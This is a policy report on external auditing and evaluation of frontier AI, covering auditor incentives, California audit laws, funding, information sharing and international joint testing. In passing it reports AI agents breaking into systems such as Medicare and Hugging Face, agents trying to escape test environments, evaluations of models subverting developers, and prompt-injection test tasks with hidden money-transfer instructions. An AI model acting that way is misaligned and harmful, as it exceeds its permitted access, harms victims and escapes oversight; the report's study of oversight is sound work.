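The bounty gives auditors no reward for deterring unsafe behavior, although it looks efficient because the government pays only when they catch an unsafe company. In the first row, a good auditor makes every company behave, so it catches nobody and loses the unit it invested. Auditors therefore stop investing, and companies become unsafe again. A bigger bounty doesn't help, because a good auditor still has nobody to catch.

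The revocable fee works in the first row because auditors earn it for deterring unsafe behaviour as well as for catching it. The fee only has to be slightly more than the extra cost of good testing.

In the second row the government wastes its money, because the companies would be safe anyway and a poor auditor therefore collects 1.2 units for doing nothing. When enough auditors have stopped investing, some companies start taking risks again, so even this scheme doesn't keep every auditor good. In the last row, good auditors miss too many unsafe companies to keep their fees, so they give up, and the government stops paying. Bova et al. see this as an advantage if the risk is so small that society would prefer companies to work fast, because the auditors don't slow them down for long.

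The scheme depends on the government finding out what auditors missed. If it finds out only half the time, a poor auditor in the first row keeps the fee half the time and earns 0.6 units on average, while a good one earns 0.2. The fee would have to be more than 2 units to make good testing worthwhile. This is a serious problem for AI, because OpenAI took about two months to discover that its own model had broken into Australia's Medicare portal. A government that relies on private auditors therefore needs its own people to look for incidents, as Gujarat's engineers did when they repeated the measurements.

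Bova et al. also compare private auditors with a public regulator that catches unsafe companies equally often. The regulator never stops investing, so it prevents more unsafe behaviour, but it also keeps slowing companies down where the risk is small. Private auditors do better if the government doesn't know how large the risk is.

That result partly follows from the assumption that a public regulator can't relax when risks turn out to be small. It also matters less when AI can do great harm to people outside the company. If such harm is about a fifth as large as society's benefit from having the new system as soon as possible, too much regulation stops being an important concern. So the model gives a state less reason to prefer private auditors for catastrophic risks, for which Stein and colleagues would already use a public body. The benefit of paying auditors also shrinks when the market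 has ten companies instead of fifty, and frontier AI has fewer than ten leading companies.

### How much an audit can assure

If a government could tell how thorough an audit was, it could pay good auditors more than bad ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating thoroughness on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

In January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level that existing practice offered. At this level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe a particular system's properties. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential material, takes less on trust and looks at the risks of the company as a whole. At AAL-3, the auditor takes even less on trust, and at AAL-4, the auditor can rule out that the company has deceived it in any way that matters.

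Suppose a developer shows an auditor a good test result. At the lowest level, the auditor might check that the test was sound. One level up, she might also interview the staff who ran it and look for other tests with worse results. At the highest level, she would have to be sure that nobody had hidden any such results from her.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every developer whose systems are within about a year of the best, and AAL-2 in the near term for the leading companies. They write that AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. By this standard, METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026, with access like an employee's, looks closer to AAL-2. Apollo's work at OpenAI, which the company treated as covering part of one model's training, looks closer to AAL-1. Newspapers described both as embedded evaluation, so readers would have learned more from a published level than from that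 name.

The level wouldn't show whether the auditor was independent. To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that developers offer every auditor the same standard terms so that developers can't shop for a lenient one, and that people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created after Enron. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. Audit findings would lapse when the facts behind them changed, for example after a major update to a model.

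Brundage and colleagues would give private auditors more of the sensitive work than Stein and colleagues would, including access to models' internals and training, which auditors could examine on the company's premises under strict confidentiality agreements. Such an agreement may be enough to protect a trade secret, but it is weak protection for instructions that could help somebody start an epidemic. Brundage and colleagues want to avoid relying entirely on governments for skill and speed. They have a point, since the American centre has good testers but the White House stopped it from publishing. However, several of the plan's 48 authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would get more work if governments adopted it.

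### California's two laws

An early version of the 2025 California bill that became SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to meet objections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In September 2026 the state passed two laws about auditors instead.

SB 813 creates a class of expert auditors called independent verification organisations (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how to choose and remove them. A verifier may charge the company it assesses a market-rate fee, but the fee can't depend on the result. It must also send the state a yearly report on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence.

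SB 813's ban on result-based fees is sensible, but it doesn't stop the developer from hiring a different auditor the next year. In the earlier example, the $5 million the auditor would lose by reporting a failure is all future fees, so the bill wouldn't reduce that loss.

AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that day only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits that the law covers. Auditors can't look for a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company in which they have an interest likely to affect their judgement. An earlier version also made auditors wait twelve months before joining a company they had audited, but the final version seems to let them apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

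Neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit, and this is explicit in SB 813. The laws also define an audit narrowly, as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent may fall outside this definition.

| Measure | Who must undergo an audit | Who may do it | Date | Consequences | Source |
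|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Nobody | Verifiers that the state designates, though developers may use others | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | A verifier can lose its status; courts may take an audit into account | CalMatters |
| AB 1405 | Nobody | Only registered auditors | 1 January 2029 | An auditor can lose its registration and face the attorney general | CalMatters |
| Recommendations of November 2026 | Major developers | Licensed verifiers | None until legislators act | A verifier can lose its licence; the state can order a dangerous model to shut down | CalMatters |

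Earlier versions of SB 813 gave developers a much stronger reason to volunteer. If a private body had certified a model, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and anyone the model harmed would have had to prove otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This is better for victims because a lenient audit protects the developer less, but it also gives developers less reason to pay for an audit.

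Supervising private auditors also costs public money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the responsible agency expected an earlier version of the register to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure is as much as the American testing centre received in 2026.

### What California's experts recommended

After the summer's break-ins, Governor Gavin Newsom asked four experts to suggest changes to the state's AI laws and ordered agencies to bring in both auditor laws faster. The resulting proposals, which the state published in November, go much further than either law. According to the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum standards itself, and developers would have to accept independent testing throughout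 training, development and deployment.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a plan in which licensed verifiers would turn the state's standards into tests and give regulators their findings without redactions. This would help with a problem METR had at Anthropic, which redacted much of the evidence before publication, although the public still wouldn't see everything. Audits would also have consequences, as one did in Gujarat, because officials could order a model to shut down at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The developer could challenge the order in court.

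The report also suggests that California consider assigning auditors to developers itself. This would do more for auditors' independence than any of the report's other proposals, because an auditor would no longer lose the next job by reporting a failure. It is also one of the more tentative proposals, since the report only suggests considering it.

None of this is law yet, though legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised quick action on incident reports and shutdown powers but didn't mention auditors in the statement CalMatters quotes. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts, had proposed a market of licensed private regulators years earlier, so the panel's preference for one isn't surprising.

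CNBC reports that Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards licensed verifiers, and that the FRONTIER Act in Congress would introduce them nationally. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, sponsored SB 813 and helped draft the federal bill. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, thinks that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

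Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. That makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. California could reduce this risk by letting verifiers add their own tests, so that developers can't prepare only for the tests they know about in advance.

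### Who could pay instead

Evaluators had little money until recently. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months, CNBC reports, but it still had fewer than 50 full-time staff. It has placed six people at Anthropic, and doing the same at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36. Vals AI, which tests how well models do professional work, grew from eight employees to about thirty during 2026 and raised $40 million from investors. Investors usually want a company to find more customers, and an evaluator's most obvious customers are developers.

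Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluators. It justified this by citing the urgency of the work and said the money should eventually come from a pool or from governments. Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists also wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to use evaluators who keep full control of what they write, and to give several groups the same access as the developer's own safety staff, according to Jefferson Public Radio. If one evaluator then left out an awkward finding, another might publish it.

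A state could fill the fund with a levy on developers' revenue. If frontier developers together earned $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million, more than METR's recent commitments. A developer couldn't reduce its payment by choosing an easier auditor. The United States uses a similar method to fund the board that inspects accountants, through a fee based mostly on the market value of listed companies.

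California's experts instead suggested a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors. But a developer could lower the surcharge by buying a cheaper and probably shallower audit. And the money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service, so evaluators would depend on their clients as much as before.

Donations avoid some of these problems, but donors can stop giving, and a donor who owns shares in a developer has a financial interest in the result. An evaluator funded by donations should therefore disclose its donors, as one funded by fees should disclose its clients.

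With a common fund, somebody also has to decide which evaluator examines which developer. If the developers' association decided, evaluators would have one powerful client instead of several. A minister could send the strictest evaluators to companies he disliked. A public agency could instead draw lots among the evaluators qualified for each job and publish the result, so that a developer or minister who wanted a different evaluator would have to ask openly.

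## What can evaluators learn, and what can they share?

An evaluator chosen by lot would still depend on the developer for information, and she might not be free to share what she learned with governments, other institutes or the public. If the developer expects her to share its secrets, it will reveal fewer of them.

### From the developer to the evaluator

ITPro reports that OpenAI's assessors can access source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo will use such material to judge four claims listed by Mowshowitz, including that OpenAI's models haven't tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use.

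Files may not settle that claim, because an engineer may remember an odd episode that no monitor flagged. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Even if OpenAI always agreed to these requests, an engineer who wanted to report something her manager had ignored would know that the company would hear about the conversation first.

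Apollo also can't publish everything it learns. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This right is useful because readers may suspect the worst, but they will learn less from a refusal if OpenAI also refuses to confirm harmless information.

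### Why wider sharing can reduce what developers reveal

Suppose a developer gains $5 million from having an institute test its model, because the tests find flaws the developer can fix. The institute shares the results with foreign institutes, each of which has a 2% chance of leaking them, and a leak would cost the developer $50 million. With one recipient, the expected loss is $1 million. With five, the chance of a leak is about 9.6% and the expected loss is $4.8 million, so the developer still agrees to the test. With six, the expected loss is $5.7 million, so the developer refuses and none of the six recipients gets any results.

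*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) warns of this and adds that it does the most damage if an institute can't compel disclosure or doesn't know what to ask for.

A developer also reveals less if it expects to be punished for a bad result. In the running example, 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. Suppose developers have doubts about 100 of the 1,000, including 40 of the dangerous ones. If the institute only gives advice and developers repair whatever fails, they have little reason to hide anything, and the better test adds about 3.87 units per model.

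Now suppose the government blocks every model that fails but can't demand access. Developers release the 100 doubtful models untested and submit the other 900. The institute catches 8 of the 10 dangerous models among the 900 but also blocks 89 safe ones. The country avoids 800 units of harm and gives up 970 units of benefit, which leaves it 0.17 units per model worse off than with no test. If the government could demand every model, the same blocking rule would leave it 2.65 units per model better off. So a state that wants to attach penalties to test results should secure access to the models first.

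### Asking and compelling

California has tried to compel OpenAI to share information. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026, served OpenAI an investigative subpoena later that month, and sued in November. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigations. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI had supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and an independent one, told the affected organisations, and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. No court has tested the allegations.

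By contrast, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examined OpenAI's internal records by invitation and published their findings about six weeks after the attack. The public has so far learned more from those findings than from the subpoena. But the comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI agreed to the scope of the voluntary investigation and did not risk a fine from it. Bonta wants penalties, so the company's lawyers have good reason to hand over as little as the law allows. He also could not obtain records that OpenAI never kept, though a legislature could reduce that problem by requiring developers to keep them.

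American bank examiners can demand a bank's records, and they keep most of their criticism confidential. Since 2006, a bank has also been able to show them legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. Banks therefore lose less by being open, but depositors don't hear about problems. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings that its customers didn't know about.

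In aviation, one body collects reports of mistakes and another punishes them. American pilots can report their own unintentional violations to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. Pilots who report within ten days usually escape a penalty from the aviation regulator, although crimes and accidents aren't covered. A similar scheme for AI would suit near misses, such as when an agent tries and fails to leave its test environment. It would be less suitable for the Hugging Face break-in, because the victim has a claim to know who did it.

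### The American agreements

The American centre relies on agreements with AI companies. In August 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, it signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. These would give it access to major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding, so either company could have stopped cooperating without breaking the law.

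The centre signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, 2026). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had also renegotiated the two older partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan. All five companies now cooperate on testing before release.

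News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers often give the centre versions with reduced or no safeguards. These versions are useful because a model may refuse to do things it is able to do. For example, a model might refuse 98 of 100 requests to break into a test network, but succeed at 60 of the 100 once the developer removes its safeguards. A tester who saw only the public version might conclude that the model was bad at hacking, and would discover the mistake when somebody found a jailbreak. Versions without safeguards are also more attractive to thieves, so this access requires better security.

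Staff from elsewhere in government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, the centre's group of experts on AI and national security. They can contribute classified knowledge that no developer has. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft said the centre's expertise complements the company's own testing. People at several agencies may therefore learn what a model can do, including agencies that might want to use its abilities themselves.

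Outsiders learn much less than evaluators do. As far as the public record shows, the government hasn't released the agreements themselves, so outsiders can't check how much time testers get, which agencies receive the results, or whether a developer can veto publication. Since the White House stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, they have depended mostly on what developers choose to report about the tests.

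### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also learn things informally, when an employee points them to the right log or mentions a worry. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. He said that the company gave no details and that "talking to METR was my job".

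Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed the access for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

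OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. It denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, saying it generally keeps employment matters private, and METR declined to comment. A developer that gives evaluators access does need to be able to discipline staff who share material outside the agreed terms, but "mishandling sensitive information" could describe either a serious leak or an overly frank answer.

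The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Balesni said publicly that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones, CNBC reports. He isn't a neutral witness, but employees who don't know exactly what the three did can't know how to avoid doing it. In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three asked the company to set out how staff may work with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

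Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR. That hasn't happened, since METR was among the four assessors OpenAI named in November. The company also published protocols that cover its rules for discussions between employees and assessors. At least for Apollo, those rules make it clearer what staff are allowed to do but restrict them more, because contact beyond the approved list has to go through the company.

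Existing law gives such employees limited protection. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't list private evaluators, so an engineer who tells METR about the same danger has no protection under that provision. California could add accredited evaluators to the list, perhaps only for conversations on the developer's premises.

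### What institutes can share with each other

Thurnherr's scheme deals with the second step. She wrote it for the British and American institutes, which get more information from developers than the other members of the International Network do. Sharing some of that information could earn the other members' trust, help them become useful partners and bring national standards closer together.

If a piece of information would bring such a benefit, Thurnherr asks whether it includes sensitive or proprietary material and whether a leak could help somebody build more capable AI or threaten national security.

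| Category | Answers | Example | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | No to both | A definition of an AI incident | The whole Network |
| "Gray area" | At least one unclear, neither yes | Detailed methods for drawing out dangerous abilities | Decided case by case |
| "High trust" | Yes to at least one | Test results before a model's release | Not the Network for now; perhaps a trusted ally |

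Information can change category depending on when it is shared and in how much detail. The same test results drop to the grey area once the model is on sale, though a developer may still object if an institute shares them in detail without asking. A full report on a cyberattack at a frontier developer is high-trust information because it shows thieves where to look, but a shorter version might be safe to circulate.

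Thurnherr also sees drawbacks to sharing harmless information. If every institute adopts the same methods, all of them may miss the same flaw. Once an institute has persuaded others to follow a research plan, it may find the plan harder to correct. She expects the scheme to need frequent revision, partly because an institute with legal powers over developers would depend less on their goodwill and could share more without losing its access. The danger from leaks would remain.

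### A warning for an ally

Suppose the UK institute finds, three weeks before a model's release, that the model can break into the software that controls Dutch water pumps. The finding is proprietary and would help attackers, so the scheme keeps it from the Network. The scheme leaves open whether Britain should tell the Netherlands.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that attackers will use the model against the pumps in the first month after its release, doing $400 million of damage, and that the Dutch can prevent this if they are warned before release. The warning is then worth $40 million to them. With the earlier figures, telling one ally creates an expected loss of $1 million from leaks. Sharing is worthwhile for the two countries together, but the British institute and the developer bear the risk while the Dutch get the benefit. Thurnherr's two questions don't settle such a case, because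 they measure how risky the information is, not how much the recipient needs it. Her categories also make sharing easier after release, when this warning would come too late.

Britain could reduce the risk by sharing only part of the finding. The Dutch operator needs to know which software to repair and by what date, but not which model found the flaw or how. Intelligence agencies already do this with "tearline" reports, which put a less secret version below a line so that the reader can detach it and pass it on. An attacker who sees the repair may still work out the flaw, but the operator would have a head start.

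The host government may still not want to warn its ally. The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for spying and cyber operations. It could face the same choice over a flaw that a model finds in an American test. The British institute might never find the flaw itself if, as Politico reported in the autumn, the White House asks developers to keep new models from foreign partners. Allies would do better to agree before any test that the host government will tell them within, say, 48 hours if it finds a threat to their hospitals or water supply.

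### Inspections that reveal too much

Rival states have a harder problem, because each may use what it learns against the other. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections under an arms agreement must reveal enough to show whether a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger that state. They argue that often no level of inspection meets both conditions.

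Suppose two states are considering an agreement not to train models above a certain size, and they rate inspections from 0 to 10 by how much they reveal. Inspectors need at least level 6 to catch cheating, but above level 4 they would learn enough about a data centre to sabotage it or copy the methods used there. No level would catch cheating without exposing this information, so the states don't sign, even if each would prefer that both comply. If a new technique let inspectors detect cheating at level 3, the states could agree on level 3 or 4.

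Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this conflict in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the competition between great powers before the Second World War, and in the Cold War. Iraq had some reason to fear the inspections. American newspapers reported in January 1999 that the United States had used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. AI developers in China and the United States would have similar reasons to distrust inspectors from the other country.

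States have sometimes agreed on a level of inspection that both sides could accept. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The treaty standardised the sensors, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight to check that it carried nothing else. The United States and Russia have both since left the treaty, so an acceptable level of inspection doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last.

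Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson study a different obstacle in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). A state may know that another is breaking a rule but stay silent because publishing the evidence would expose a spy or reveal what a satellite can do. They argue that an international body can solve this "disclosure dilemma" if it can receive secrets, check them and act on them without making them public. States then share more, and the body gets better at finding violations.

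The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, became more willing to use states' intelligence in the early 1990s and improved its protection of what they gave it. In February 1993, American officials showed the agency's board satellite pictures of a North Korean site where they suspected hidden nuclear waste, and the agency demanded an inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so better information didn't produce compliance.

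A shared AI body that protected secrets well could receive the finding about the Dutch pumps from Britain and warn every affected country without naming the source. But Carnegie and Carson also recognise that such a body depends on the states with the best intelligence, which can choose what to reveal. An AI body that got most of its information from the United States might learn much about Chinese models and little about American ones, and its secrecy would make the imbalance hard to see. It would help if the body could run some of its own tests on open-weight models.

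### Testing without revealing everything

In the simplest secure arrangement, evaluators work at the developer's offices on the developer's computers and can't take the model or the records away. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include a secure on-site environment of this kind. This protects the developer's secrets well but does little to keep the evaluators' test questions secret, because the developer may be able to see them and train its next model to pass.

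States can also use their own classified information to test models. In 2024 Anthropic let the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, test a Claude model in a top-secret environment. The agency later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, which the company used to build a filter that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. Neither the government's weapons knowledge nor the company's weights had to be published. But this was a company working with its own government, and the two could already trust each other to some extent.

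A secure enclave could protect both sides with less need for trust. It is a sealed part of a computer chip that runs a program without letting even the machine's owner look inside. The developer sends in an encrypted model, the evaluator sends in encrypted questions, and only the agreed result comes out, such as the number of correct answers. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has piloted this with the UK institute and Anthropic, but the pilot used a small public model instead of a secret one.

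In October 2025 researchers broke into several leading enclave designs with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which a developer has if it owns the machine. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a rival could hide a back door in testing infrastructure that two states build together, so each would need to inspect it, as the observed country inspected the aircraft under Open Skies.

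Even a perfect enclave would help with only some evaluations. It suits a fixed set of questions, but an evaluator looking for unknown flaws needs to read the answers and change her approach, and each answer she reads may reveal protected information. An enclave also can't replace an interview with an engineer. The result may also need to stay secret if it shows that a model can attack a particular power grid.

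A cheaper technique could help verify records. A developer can compute a short code called a hash from its training logs and give it to an auditor on the day it makes them. The code reveals practically nothing about the logs, but if anyone changes even one character, the logs will no longer match it. A state could later demand the logs and check that nobody had altered them, though this would not show whether the developer had left something out from the start.

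Evaluators in 2026 rely mostly on contracts, controlled rooms and special access through the developer's own systems. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) names secure access for independent evaluators as a research priority, so the better tools are evidently not ready for routine use. Two allies could start with a controlled room today, but rivals would probably have to wait for something closer to a reliable enclave.

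### Incident reports between states

After an incident, the affected state needs to know quickly, and informing it often requires sharing fewer secrets. Australia needed to know that somebody had entered its Medicare portal and through which flaw, but it didn't need the model's weights.

Other industries have rules for reporting accidents. In 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing about the Chernobyl disaster until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation two days later. Within five months, states had negotiated a convention that requires them to notify, directly or through the IAEA, any country that a nuclear accident might affect. AI accidents are harder to detect from another country. Even the developer may not notice them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes that OpenAI says it learned of the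 attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face.

States also have to agree on what counts as an incident. Bonta counts at least 80 at OpenAI, while the company has notified more than 100 organisations. Both numbers may be right, since one incident can affect several organisations. Thurnherr wants institutes to settle such questions early, including how much damage an incident must do to count and what it means for an AI system to cause it. Without a common definition, a government that reports every failed escape will look more dangerous than one that reports only successful break-ins.

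On 9 November 2026, the leaders of nine countries, including Britain, France, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, said in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) that they are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning. On the specifics, they only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones between governments, between companies or between the two. They also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration sets no deadline for a report and names no office to receive one.

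It does sensibly include "precursor signals", so a government could share a near miss before anyone suffers harm. Governments also commit to confidential channels for employees to raise concerns about systemic risks without retaliation. Such a channel could help someone in Korbak's position, if his country set one up and the law protected him for using it. But the United States didn't sign, and neither did Google, Meta or xAI. A British official who learned of an incident at one of those companies would have no promise from the US government to rely on.

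States will also want assurance that they won't be punished for reporting incidents. In November 2021, South African scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days many countries had banned travel from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that these countries were punishing it for good science. A host state that reported an AI incident might see other countries ban its developers' models. Signatories could promise not to impose a general ban on a state's models over an incident it reported within 48 hours, while keeping the right to block the model involved until its developer fixed it.

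## Should evaluation be national, mutually recognised or international?

A state that promises to keep another state's models on its market will want to know who has tested them. It could test every model itself. Under mutual recognition, states agree to accept each other's test results or certificates, so a model that passed in Britain could go on sale in Canada without a second test. States could also set up one international body and all rely on its verdicts.

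### What each arrangement would cost

Suppose ten states want the same ten models tested every year. If each runs an institute with the British budget of £66 million, they spend £660 million between them. With mutual recognition, each model needs only one test, so the testing costs £66 million. If each state also spends £5 million a year checking the others' work, the total is £116 million. An international body would need roughly as many testers as mutual recognition, plus an administration.

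Developers would save money too. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the American think tank CSIS, argues that having to show a product is safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions is inefficient and often prohibitively expensive.

The table assumes that one test takes four weeks.

| | Separate national tests | Mutual recognition | One international body |
|---|---|---|---|
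| Yearly cost for ten states | £660 million | About £116 million | Probably similar to mutual recognition |
| Delay before release | 4 weeks if the tests run together, 40 if they run in turn | 4 weeks | 4 weeks, plus the time members need to agree on a verdict |
| Who sees a model's secrets | Ten institutes | One institute | One body with staff from many states |
| Whom a state has to trust | Its own testers | Every institute whose results it accepts | The body and its most powerful members |
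| A state without an institute | Reads whatever others publish | Can accept results but has little influence on the tests | Has a vote and receives the results |

The extra money spent on separate tests does improve safety somewhat. In the running example, a second institute with its own methods catches 8 of the 10 dangerous models that pass the first test. But a third catches fewer than two more, and the remaining seven catch almost none.

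Testing by ten institutes also means that a developer's secrets can leak from any of them. The developer in the earlier example refused to be tested once six institutes would receive the results, so it would also refuse if ten would. With mutual recognition, one institute receives the secrets and shares only its verdict. An international body is also a single recipient, but some of its staff might come from governments that want to help their own developers.

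A different weakness of mutual recognition is that developers may all choose the weakest tester. Suppose nine of the ten institutes use the better test, which catches 80% of dangerous models, and the tenth uses the weaker one, which catches 30%. If all developers go to the tenth, the gain from testing and blocking falls from 2.65 units per model to 0.4. If each model is instead assigned to an institute at random, the average gain is about 2.4. An agreement can therefore keep most of its benefit despite one weak member, as long as developers can't choose their tester.

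### What the International Network has done

The International Network doesn't fit any of these arrangements, because no member has to accept another's results. It is closer to a forum where testers compare methods. CSIS lists the network's ten members as Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the founding statement but did not become members.

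The members have run three joint tests. For the first, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They checked its academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and whether it made up facts when asked about a given text.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second joint testing exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, covering harms such as violent crime and breaches of privacy. The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. An AI model that graded the answers also agreed with human graders more often in some languages than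 in others. A state that relies on English-language tests could therefore overestimate how safe a model is for its own citizens.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third joint test, which studied agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

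To test for fraud and leaks, the testers assembled 158 tasks, half for each risk, and ran them in English and eight other languages, including Hindi, Kiswahili and Korean. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file contained hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, the risk was accidental. For example, an agent had to post several tweets from a file, one of which included a password. A safe agent would leave that tweet out or ask the user about it.

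All the tools in this part were fake, so no real money moved when an agent tried to transfer it. That made the test less realistic, but after the break-ins of 2026 it looks like a sensible precaution. Two AI models graded the agents' behaviour, and people then checked the grades. Seah and colleagues write that the members mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, and that the results mattered less. They refer to the tested models only as A and B, so a ministry can't use the report to decide which one to buy.

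The United States isn't among the listed participants in the second or third test, although it hosts most frontier developers.

When the Network changed its name in December 2025, Britain became its coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. A narrower purpose may help keep the United States in the group, because governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to count successful cyberattacks. But it also means the Network offers even less guidance on what should happen when a model does badly.

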